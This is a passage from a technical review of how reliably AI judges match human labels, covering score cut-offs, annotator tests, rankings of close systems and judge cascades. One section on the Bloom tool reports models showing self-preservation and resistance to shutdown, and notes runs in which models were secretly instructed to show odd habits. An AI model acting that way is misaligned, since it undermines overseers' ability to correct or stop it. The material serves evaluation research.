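| **Human: held** | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| **Human: partial** | 10 | 47 | 10 |
| **Human: full** | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The paper counts partial capitulation as giving in. With that cut-off, the annotator and the judge agree on 78% of responses, with a kappa of 0.51. If only full capitulation counts, raw agreement rises to 82% but kappa falls to 0.31, because few responses now count as giving in.

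The cut-off also changes the direction of the errors. With the lower cut-off, the judge flags 22 responses that the annotator didn't and misses 12 that the annotator did. With the higher one, it flags 12 that the annotator didn't and misses 16. The judge used the middle label more often than the annotator (81 responses versus 67), so it is not simply strict or lenient.

The cut-off also affects which model looks most stable. Nemotron 3 Super gave in at least partly on 23% of the 90 questions, the lowest rate, but gave in fully on 10%, the second-highest rate. GPT-OSS 20B at its low reasoning setting gave in at least partly on 29% and fully on 2%. The two models gave in fully on nine and two questions respectively, so that difference could be chance.

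More careful judging may not settle which responses belong in the middle category. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses on the three-label scale agreed on 67% of them, compared with 62% for the annotator and the judge on the full set. The scoring scheme may be part of the reason, because it combines changes of position with hedging. A response that maintains the original position and adds a caveat can get the same label as one that half abandons it.

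### Bloom's cut-off at 7

Cut-offs matter more when they determine how often a model appears to misbehave. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. AI agents turn a description of the behaviour into scenarios and play them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

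A behavior counts as present in a transcript that scores 7 or more, and the *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that reach that score. For self-preservation, Anthropic reported rates of 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B only 0.23. The team had refined the judge's prompts using mistakes made by the two leading models, which probably gave those two an advantage.

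With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus may still be the better judge, since both scored the same transcripts and an approximate paired test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But that test doesn't adjust for Opus having been the best of 11.

Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), because rank correlation does not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient for a cut-off of 7. Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, they found no consistent pattern. Some of those transcripts were very technical, and others involved behaviour that people could interpret differently.

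A judge that agrees with humans at the extremes is unlikely to put a transcript that deserves a 1 or a 10 on the wrong side of 7. But it can still get a model's elicitation rate wrong if the model produces many transcripts that fall in between.

Error rates estimated from only 40 labels are very uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose people score 20 of the 40 transcripts at 7 or more, and the judge flags 18 of those and one of the other 20. The true positive rate is then 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. The false positive rate is 5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 25%. A false positive rate of 10% is well within that interval and would produce an elicitation rate of 0.10 for a model that never showed the behaviour.

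Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages. This is partly because scores that average 9.5 out of 10 have little room to vary, whereas an average of 5.5 could come from a mix of 1s and 10s. Still, a scenario that averages about 6 or 7 can count as misbehaviour in one run and not in the next.

Most of that instability probably comes from the conversations. When the team had judges score the same transcript five times, the Claude models hardly ever changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with higher average scores.

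### Moving the cut-off to 6 or 8

A different cut-off could change the order of two models, as in this invented example with 100 transcripts each:

| | Scored 1–5 | Scored 6 | Scored 7 | Scored 8–10 | Rate at 6 | Rate at 7 | Rate at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 40 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Model A looks worse than Model B at Bloom's cut-off, but Model B looks worse when the cut-off is one point higher or lower. Predicting the effect of moving the cut-off requires knowing how many of each model's transcripts scored exactly 6 and exactly 7, because the elicitation rate and average score don't provide enough information.

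To find the cut-off that best matches human judgment, researchers need human labels for transcripts that score near it. Labelling 100 transcripts with a score of 6 would show what share of them people consider to show the behaviour, to within about 10 percentage points. Each behaviour would need its own set of labels, because a 6 for flattery may not mean the same as a 6 for sabotage. Bloom's 40 labelled transcripts average between three and four per behaviour, spread over the whole scale.

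Large differences between models are less sensitive to the exact cut-off. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with those from the same models uninstructed. The instructions clearly raised the elicitation rate for nine of the ten habits. For defending the moral worth of objects, it rose from almost zero to about 70%. The exception was self-promotion, and the team found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong behaviours, but it doesn't show that a rate of 0.10 is really lower than one of 0.15.

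### Changing the cut-off through the prompt

A judge's prompt can move its cut-off even if the scale and the official pass mark stay the same. The judges in AgentJudgeBench were instructed to give a score of 1 by default when they had no reference plan. Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5 and tested the judges on the hardest tasks, where the user's request was vague. Agreement rose by at most 1 percentage point on plans from three of the models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two smallest models, whose plans often contained mistakes.

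The original default had led the judges to overrate these weaker plans. Agreement was high on better plans, but that is weak evidence of the judges' skill. If a plan's quality is p, a judge that always gives 1 has an agreement of 1 − |p − 1| = p, so its average agreement equals the average quality of the plans. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans for the hardest tasks, such a judge would score 84.5%, about the same as the six judges' average of 84.3%.

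Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. *UDHRBench* tested four judges on whether answers complied with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It compared detailed instructions alone with the same instructions plus four examples, a clear case and a borderline one for each verdict. In the table, the arrows show the change after adding the examples, and d′ and c follow from the published counts:

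| Judge | Missed violations | False flags | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 | 2.5 → 2.5 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Gemini | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 | 2.3 → 2.4 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| Grok | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 | 2.3 → 2.3 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| Fanar | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 | 1.7 → 1.8 | 1.51 → 1.02 |

The examples barely changed how well the judges distinguished violations from compliant answers. They made three judges slightly less likely to flag an answer and Fanar much more likely to, which supports the paper's interpretation that examples mainly adjust the threshold. Fanar's figures are less certain because its safety filter did not refuse exactly the same items each time.

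In both set-ups, misses outnumber false flags for every judge except ChatGPT, though only slightly for Gemini without examples. With the shortest prompt, Gemini made more false flags (224) than misses (189), although the paper says misses outnumber false flags for all its prompts.

These counts exclude answers that the human annotators had called partially aligned, which makes the task easier. The judges also had to decide whether 711 of those answers were violations. With instructions alone, ChatGPT called 62% of them violations and Fanar only 9%. From strictest to most lenient, the four judges ranked in the same order as they did by c on the clear cases, and adding the examples to the prompt did not change that order. A judge's criterion on clear cases may therefore roughly predict how it will label ambiguous ones.

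Some of the "misses" may be disagreements about human rights rather than oversights. The two annotators had also written the questions, and they counted an answer as a violation if it endorsed heavier policing of high-crime neighbourhoods. Their agreement on 270 answers was high (weighted kappa 0.80), but another panel of experts might have set a different threshold for a violation.

### Pass-or-fail consistency without labels

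Correct labels are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the quality of pass-or-fail verdicts from the judge's scores alone. Educational testers have statistics for this purpose, and Zhu tried two of them on the constructed science answers, where the correct verdicts are known. One is the dependability index:

Φ(λ) = E(μ − λ)² / E(X − λ)²

Here λ is the pass mark as a share of the checklist, X is the share of the actual checklist's lines that an answer satisfies, and μ is the share it would satisfy on an unlimited set of similar lines. The index compares average squared distances from the pass mark, so although it lies between 0 and 1, it is not the probability of a correct decision.

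The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, does estimate a probability. It is the chance that an answer's result on the ten lines matches the result it would get on the unlimited set. For each statistic, Zhu compared the value from the judge's verdicts with the value from the correct ones:

| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), correct verdicts | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, correct verdicts |
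|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Both statistics treat the choice of checklist lines as a source of error, so a perfect scorer would get only 0.54 to 0.68 on the first and 0.75 to 0.85 on the second. At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge scores higher than the correct verdicts on both. The statistics suit a school that wants to know whether a student would pass a different version of the test, but they don't help someone check whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

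The judge's actual accuracy also depends on how unusable replies are counted. The table leaves out 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's replies for them did not contain ten readable verdicts. At a pass mark of 5, accuracy falls from 93% to 85% if these replies count as fails, and to 80% if they count as judge errors.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct labels, at least for a subset of items. If the correct labels give about the same value as the judge's labels, the value mostly reflects the test material.

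## Tests for accepting a judge and for ranking systems

Besides the cut-off for single verdicts, an evaluation needs a standard for deciding when a judge can replace people and a minimum score gap for ranking one system above another. A judge can be good enough to replace a person and still put two similar systems in the wrong order.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the judge with one person at a time, in the same spirit as the held-out human baseline. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

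1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches, and the share whose label the left-out person matches. For numeric ratings, use the distance from their ratings instead.
3. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
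4. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly higher than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of human labels.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The share of annotators the judge beats is its *winning rate*, ω. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana labels an answer "pass", while Ben, Carla and the judge all label it "fail". When Ana is left out, the judge matches both remaining people and she matches neither, so the judge is closer to them. When Ben is left out, he and the judge each match only Carla, so they tie.

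Ties count for both sides, so ρ_person − ρ_judge is the share of items on which the person is strictly closer to the others minus the share on which the judge is. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge can therefore "beat" a person who is closer to the others more often, as long as the difference is clearly below 20 items in 100.

Here is an invented result for 100 items:

| Left out | Person closer | Judge closer | Tie | p-value, ε = 0.1 | p-value, ε = 0.15 | p-value, ε = 0.2 |
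|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 14 | 66 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| Ben | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Carla | 28 | 10 | 62 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

After the correction for multiple tests, the judge beats nobody with an allowance of 0.1, only Ben with 0.15, and Ana and Ben with 0.2. With the same labels, its winning rate rises from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3, so it passes only with the largest allowance.

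### How much the allowance decides

Real datasets show the same dependence. The paper varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, all four models failed on every dataset except one, which contains restaurant ratings. Above 0.3, all four passed on almost every dataset, with SummEval the main exception. The choice of allowance therefore affects the result mostly between those two values, and the recommended allowances fall in that range: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

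This rule lets a judge fall further short of an expert than of a crowdworker. That makes sense if the aim is to save expensive labour, but not if experts are doing the work because mistakes are dangerous. The paper accepts any allowance that researchers can justify, and lists the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason. A reader who disagrees with the chosen allowance can rerun the test only if the researchers publish the individual labels.

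The allowance also matters for a judge exactly as good as a person. In the paper's simulations, such a judge passed with fewer than 50 items when the allowance was 0.2, but did not pass with allowances below 0.1. A judge can fail the test because it is worse than people or because there were too few items to tell.

With the recommended allowances and no examples in the prompt, all six models tested passed on the restaurant ratings and none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Adding four labelled examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on SummEval from 0 to 0.77. The paper attributes the improvement to the examples, which brought the spread of the models' scores closer to that of the human scores. Part of the original failure therefore probably came from how the models used the scale rather than from an inability to tell good summaries from bad.

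A judge can also do well on this test without telling good items from bad ones. On SummEval's consistency criterion, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B gave similarly lopsided scores and did at least as well as the left-out person on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all four SummEval criteria, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. The paper suggests giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

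Researchers already use the test to justify their judges. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) had three graduate students check whether 120 model answers matched the correct ones. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge's winning rate was 0.67, meaning it beat two of the three students. The paper concluded that the judge's verdicts "can be confidently relied on". That conclusion is reasonable for matching answers against a key, but a winning rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one of the methods being compared.

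### High agreement, few faults found

The choice of measure can matter even more than the allowance when positives are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI validators could find the faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The comparison label was the majority verdict of a separate group of people:

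| | Agreement | Share of faulty pairs found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Panel of AI models | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Measured by agreement, the AI panel beats both a single person and a panel of five people, which reached 0.93. But these figures imply that only 4 to 5% of the pairs were faulty, so a validator that approved every pair would also have scored about 0.95. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and does not count good pairs that were correctly approved.

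The study uses F1 to find the largest human panel that a validator can match. On BLiMP, six of seven validators did not match even one person. The best matched one person but not three, and the same was true on a second benchmark, QFrBLiMP. The panel size is easier to interpret than a pass or fail because it shows how much human labelling the validator could replace.

### How human-like is human-like?

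*Judge's Verdict*, from October 2025, asks whether a judge would stand out in a group of human raters. Three experts and 54 AI models scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. The 36 models whose scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.80 or more went on to the second step, which uses a z-score:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here κ_judge is the judge's average Cohen's kappa with the three experts, and μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the experts' kappas with one another. A judge counts as "human-like" if z is within a chosen limit of zero. One above the limit counts as "super-consistent", because it agrees with the experts more than they agree among themselves. The number of models in each class depends on the limit:

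| Limit on z | Human-like | Super-consistent | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| 1.96 | 33 | 0 | 33 |

The number of human-like models nearly triples, but only 15 of the 21 additions moved from rejected to accepted. The other six were already accepted as super-consistent at the strictest limit. The paper prefers a limit of 1 because it keeps the two accepted classes apart. That is a reason to keep the labels, but it doesn't show that 1 is the right limit.

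The z-scores also make small differences look large. The published values imply that one unit of z is roughly 0.02 to 0.03 of kappa, while sampling error on 1,994 items is about 0.01. A judge near a limit could easily fall on the other side of it if tested on a new set of answers. The zero point is also unclear, because the study reports an average kappa of 0.801 between people, yet a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04.

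A more basic difficulty is that σ_human is the spread of only three numbers, because three experts form three pairs. A judge's result therefore depends partly on how much agreement happens to vary among those pairs. If all three pairs agreed equally well, σ_human would be close to zero and almost no judge would count as human-like. If one expert were erratic, σ_human would be large and more judges would pass.

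### When few raters label the same items

Any comparison with human agreement needs items that more than one person has labelled, and these are often scarce. Consider two decisions in an invented project. In one, people agree with each other on 80% of items and a judge agrees with people on 75%. The team knows the judge's figure precisely but has to estimate the human one from a few shared items, and it deploys the judge if its figure is at least as high. In the other, the team picks the better of two judges, whose true agreement with people is 80% and 76%. If errors are independent, the chances of a wrong decision are:

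| Items used for the estimate | Deploys the judge wrongly | Picks the worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 38% |
| 100 | 13% | 25% |
| 400 | 1% | 9% |

A thousand items, each labeled by only one person, would not help with the deployment decision, because single labels cannot be used to measure how often people agree.

The alternative annotator test relies on tracking each person's labels across the whole dataset, so it cannot be used when different people labeled different items, even if every item has several labels. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of existing tests. Their own test avoids this problem because it does not use information about who gave each label, but it still needs at least three human labels per item.

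Their allowance also differs in being a share of people's own disagreement. With the default of 10%, alpha is allowed to fall from 0.8 to 0.78, or from 0.5 to 0.45, when the judge replaces one of three raters. Replacing one rater changes two of the three pairs on the panel, so the judge may disagree with people roughly 15% more than they disagree with one another.

This allowance grows as people agree less, whereas the recommended allowance in the older test is smaller for unreliable annotators. Omar and colleagues want to leave room for disagreement that is natural in subjective tasks. The older recommendation is meant to stop researchers from making a judge look good by comparing it with poor annotators. Both concerns are legitimate, and low agreement alone does not show whether the task is subjective or the annotators are poor. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if alpha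 is at least 0.2. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters, and suggest running the test separately within each group.

### From translation metrics to close rivals

A judge that does as well as a person on single items may still compare systems poorly. Machine translation researchers worked on this problem before AI judges were common, and one difficulty was ties. People often find two translations equally good, but a metric that reports many decimal places almost never gives them the same score.

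In 2023, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed giving metrics credit for correctly predicting ties, and a procedure called *tie calibration*. The procedure treats any score difference smaller than a threshold as a tie, and picks the threshold that gives the most agreement with people. Suppose people prefer the first translation in two pairs, prefer the second in one, and call two pairs a tie. The metric's score differences (first minus second) are +3.0 and −0.3 for the first two pairs, −1.5 for the third, and +0.4 and −0.2 for the ties. If only equal scores count as ties, the metric is right on two of the five pairs. It is right on four with a threshold of 0.5, and on three with a threshold of 2.

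The 2024 work by Kocmi and colleagues on score gaps, described earlier, concerned whole systems rather than single translations. For summarisation metrics, Deutsch, Dror and Roth had found in 2022 that the improvements reported in papers were usually much smaller than the differences between the systems used to validate the metric.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, applied that approach to AI judges. Their human reference was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers. They first computed Kendall's tau between each evaluator's ranking and the human one over all pairs of models, and then only over pairs whose scores on the evaluator differed by less than a given number of points:

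| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.87 means that the evaluator and people order about 93% of pairs the same way. A tau of 0.20 means they agree on 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Recent papers report improvements of about two points on these evaluators, so researchers have been relying on them in the range where they are least informative.

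Some drop is inevitable because any noisy measure does worse on the pairs that it scores closest together. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. If each verdict is a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone, so a two-point lead may be luck even if every verdict is right. Chatbot Arena's ranking is also least certain for models of similar ability. The low correlations show that small leads are unreliable, but not how much of the drop comes from the judge.

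Xu and colleagues are interested in developers who compare versions of one model, but they paired models only by similar scores on a public leaderboard. In machine translation, Kocmi and colleagues found that a given BLEU gap was much more reliable between versions of one system than between unrelated systems. If AI judges behave the same way, small gaps between versions may be more trustworthy than the table suggests.

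### The choice of opponent

AlpacaEval scores each model by how often the judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed *reference model*. If the reference is far stronger than two other models, both lose nearly every time and their scores hardly differ. Xu and colleagues showed that this is a problem even with human verdicts. They took 55,000 published votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked the models using only their contests against a single reference. They repeated this for ten references, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the official one. The correlation was lowest for a GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference. Each of these rankings uses only a fraction of the votes, which must also lower the correlation.

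WildBench, another evaluator, averages results against three references of different strength. For models less than two points apart, its combined score correlated with the human ranking at a tau of 0.46, compared with −0.33, 0 and −0.43 for the three references separately. With only 21 models, few pairs are that close, so these values are rough. The combined score also takes three times as many comparisons as a single reference. When Xu and colleagues mixed references on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, they found no consistent improvement.

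The same gap between overall and local agreement appears when a judge picks the best of several answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge choose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, such as some being easier to answer well, which don't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. The judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

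### Do more items make up for a noisy judge?

Rankings need only average scores, which is a common defence of imperfect judges. Random errors cancel over many answers, and a bias that shifts both systems' scores equally doesn't affect the comparison. If the bias differs between the systems, that difference remains however many answers the judge scores.

Suppose system A gives correct answers 60% of the time and system B 55%. A weak judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones from both. It will then accept 54% of A's answers and 52% of B's, so A is still ahead. Now suppose that B writes more confidently, and the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers. The judge will accept 56.5% of B's answers, which puts B ahead. The chance that it ranks A first is:

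| Answers per system | Same error rates for both | More of B's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

Even this poor judge can rank the two systems correctly on a large sample if its error rates are the same for both. If the rates differ, a large sample makes the wrong ranking nearly certain while narrowing the confidence interval around B's lead.

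The difference in error rates does not have to be large. With the false positive rate for A still at 30%, the order flips once

(FPR_B − FPR_A) × (1 − p_B) > J × (p_A − p_B)

where p is a system's true share of correct answers and J is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate for A. Here J is 0.4 and the systems are 5 points apart, so an extra 4.4 points of false positives on B's answers is enough. If A were 20 points better than B instead, with B still at 55%, it would take about 18. This is another reason why a judge can rank a mixed field of systems well and still fail on close rivals.

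*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, discussed earlier, shows this kind of difference, because the judge and the human rater disagreed mainly about the raw output. Both still preferred the tidied code in nearly every pair, since they saw a large improvement. They might have ranked a method differently if its output had been only slightly better or worse than the raw code.

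Leaderboards can also look right when the verdicts behind them are wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns judges that rate search results, recommends checking agreement on individual labels as well as on system rankings. Comparing two systems requires labels for outputs from both, because error rates measured on older systems may not hold for a new one. A labelled sample from each system lets researchers estimate the judge's error rates on that system and correct the system's measured score.

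## Comparisons with human labels on text tasks

How closely a judge matches people depends heavily on what it is judging. The broadest evidence comes from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 models label these items, usually with the instructions that the human raters had received. Even the version of June 2025 tests models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, so the scores are out of date. The differences between tasks are more informative. Some of GPT-4o's results were:

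| Task (dataset) | Measure | GPT-4o | Single raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar), ordinary cases | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions (LLMBar), trick cases | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversation (Topical Chat) | rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
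| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well single raters agree with the pooled label. That label includes their own ratings, which slightly inflates their agreement. GPT-4o agrees with the pooled label more than single raters do on recipes, but much less on conversation and safety.

On DICES-990, all six models that answered nearly every item had a negative kappa. Bavaresco and colleagues partly attribute this to the models' safety guardrails. Refusals alone can't explain the result, because the researchers replaced unusable replies with random labels, which pulls kappa towards zero but not below it.

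GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 matched human labels best on acceptability and verbosity, two Mixtral models matched them best on coherence and consistency, and no model matched them well on how engaging a text is. All the models matched people better on human-written text than on machine-generated text, but the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the gap. On graded ratings, the models also matched non-experts better than experts, the reverse of Narayanan's result on SummEval.

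### Nine test sets with the same judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested much newer judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used 5,003 pairs of an item and a criterion, divided into nine test sets from seven benchmarks. Two sets have yes-or-no criteria (for chemistry answers and health chatbot replies), and the other seven sets mostly have scales of three to five levels.

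Three of the judges were LLMs from their developers' cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were *decision models*, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five received the same criterion texts.

The decision models did well against the LLM judges. In 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four, and the Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

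For the seven graded sets, the table gives average quadratic-weighted kappas and offsets in levels. The kappas and the first column of offsets are for Jev and the three LLM judges:

| Test set | Judges with one another | Judges with labels | Held-out person | Offsets of the four judges | Decider's offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −1.28 to −0.77 | −0.46 |
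| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.49 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.56 to −0.35 | −0.64 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – | −0.48 to −0.26 | +0.09 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.18 to −0.09 | +0.14 |
| Replies about a topic (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.00 to +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Replies in character (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.39 to −0.27 | −0.39 |

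In every row, the judges agree with one another more than with the human labels. They still agree with the labels better than a held-out person does on four of the six sets with a human baseline. Jev and the LLM judges all give lower scores than people do on six of the seven sets, and the Decider does so on four.

The shift is largest on the essays, where about 25% of individual human ratings were a 4 or 5, compared with at most about 4% of the scores from Jev or any LLM judge. Moving all of Jev's scores up one level raises its exact matches with the labels from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% for a held-out person. The judges still rank the essays reasonably well, as their scores correlate at 0.62 to 0.72 with a separate overall score, so most of the mismatch is in where they set the threshold for each level.

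### An offset that depends on rounding

The Decider's offset of −0.46 on the essays comes from the version of the test in which it picks the most probable level. Two people rated each essay, and when their ratings were one level apart, the average fell halfway between two levels. This happened for 725 of the 1,548 labels (46.8%), and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up.

Whether the Decider looks strict or unbiased depends on how the human labels are rounded. Rounding up adds half a level to 46.8% of the labels, which raises their average by 0.23. Against the unrounded averages, the Decider's offset shrinks to −0.23. Rounding down lowers the labels by another 0.23, which brings the offset to +0.004.

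The other judges' offsets on the essays are too large to disappear this way. Jev's would shrink from −1.25 to about −0.78, and Gemini's from −0.77 to about −0.30. The problem also mostly affects panels of two raters. With three raters, a one-level disagreement never averages to a half, and the dialogue and long-answer sets contain three half-way labels in total.

### Different judges, same mistakes

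The LLM judges usually shared Jev's most confident errors, even though they work very differently from Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded sets, 84 in all, and looked up the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some repeats would happen by chance, especially if all the judges score too low. The researchers therefore calculated how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Based on those rates, 50.3% of the verdicts would be expected to repeat Jev's answer if the errors were independent.

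The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors were independent. On the essays, which were an exception, the LLM judges were wrong on all 36 verdicts, but 20 of those verdicts were even further below the label than the Decider's answer. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

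Choosing the most confident errors also tends to pick out doubtful labels. If a good classifier is almost certain and the label is different, the label may be wrong, in which case other judges that give the correct answer are counted as repeating the error. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items that the raters disagreed about. The 96.0% is strong evidence that the judges resemble one another, but weaker evidence that they are all mistaken.

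### Why a second judge adds little

A cheap judge that knows when it is unsure could keep its confident verdicts and pass the rest to a better judge. This arrangement is called a *cascade*. Its advantage over using the second judge for everything is

gain = (kept items that only the first judge gets right − kept items that only the second judge gets right) / all items

Suppose two judges each get 70 of 100 items right. A cascade keeps the first judge's 50 most confident verdicts, of which 40 are right, and sends the other 50 items to the second judge. If the judges' errors are independent, the second judge would have got 35 of the 50 kept items right, so the cascade scores 5 points higher than the second judge alone. If the second judge instead repeats nine of the first judge's ten errors on the kept items and gets 38 of the other 40 right, it would have got 39 right, and the gain falls to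 1 point.

Jev's cascades resemble the second case. Jev's confidence gives some indication of whether a verdict is correct. On six of the seven graded sets, a correct verdict had a 57 to 70% chance of having a higher confidence score than a wrong one. But in the top confidence band, where a cascade keeps Jev's verdicts, the LLM judges repeated 81 to 93% of Jev's errors.

When the researchers chose the threshold on separate items, the best Jev cascade beat the best single judge by only 1.5 points, and cascades did worse than that judge on six of the nine sets. Choosing the threshold on the test items overstates the gain, but even then the gain was at most 2.7 points, including when the researchers let the LLM judges reason for longer or read the whole rubric at once. With the more expensive models as second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price tier by more than 1.7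 points.

Cascades that start with the Decider are also limited because the Decider is already the best single judge on six of the nine sets. On the essays, Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the pairs that the Decider got wrong, so as a second judge it could correct few of the Decider's errors.

A cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge on seven of the nine sets at less than half the cost. Some escalation rules can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people, but they can't make the second judge more accurate.

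### Nine judges, about two votes

Shared errors also limit judges that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item's correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the nine were worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

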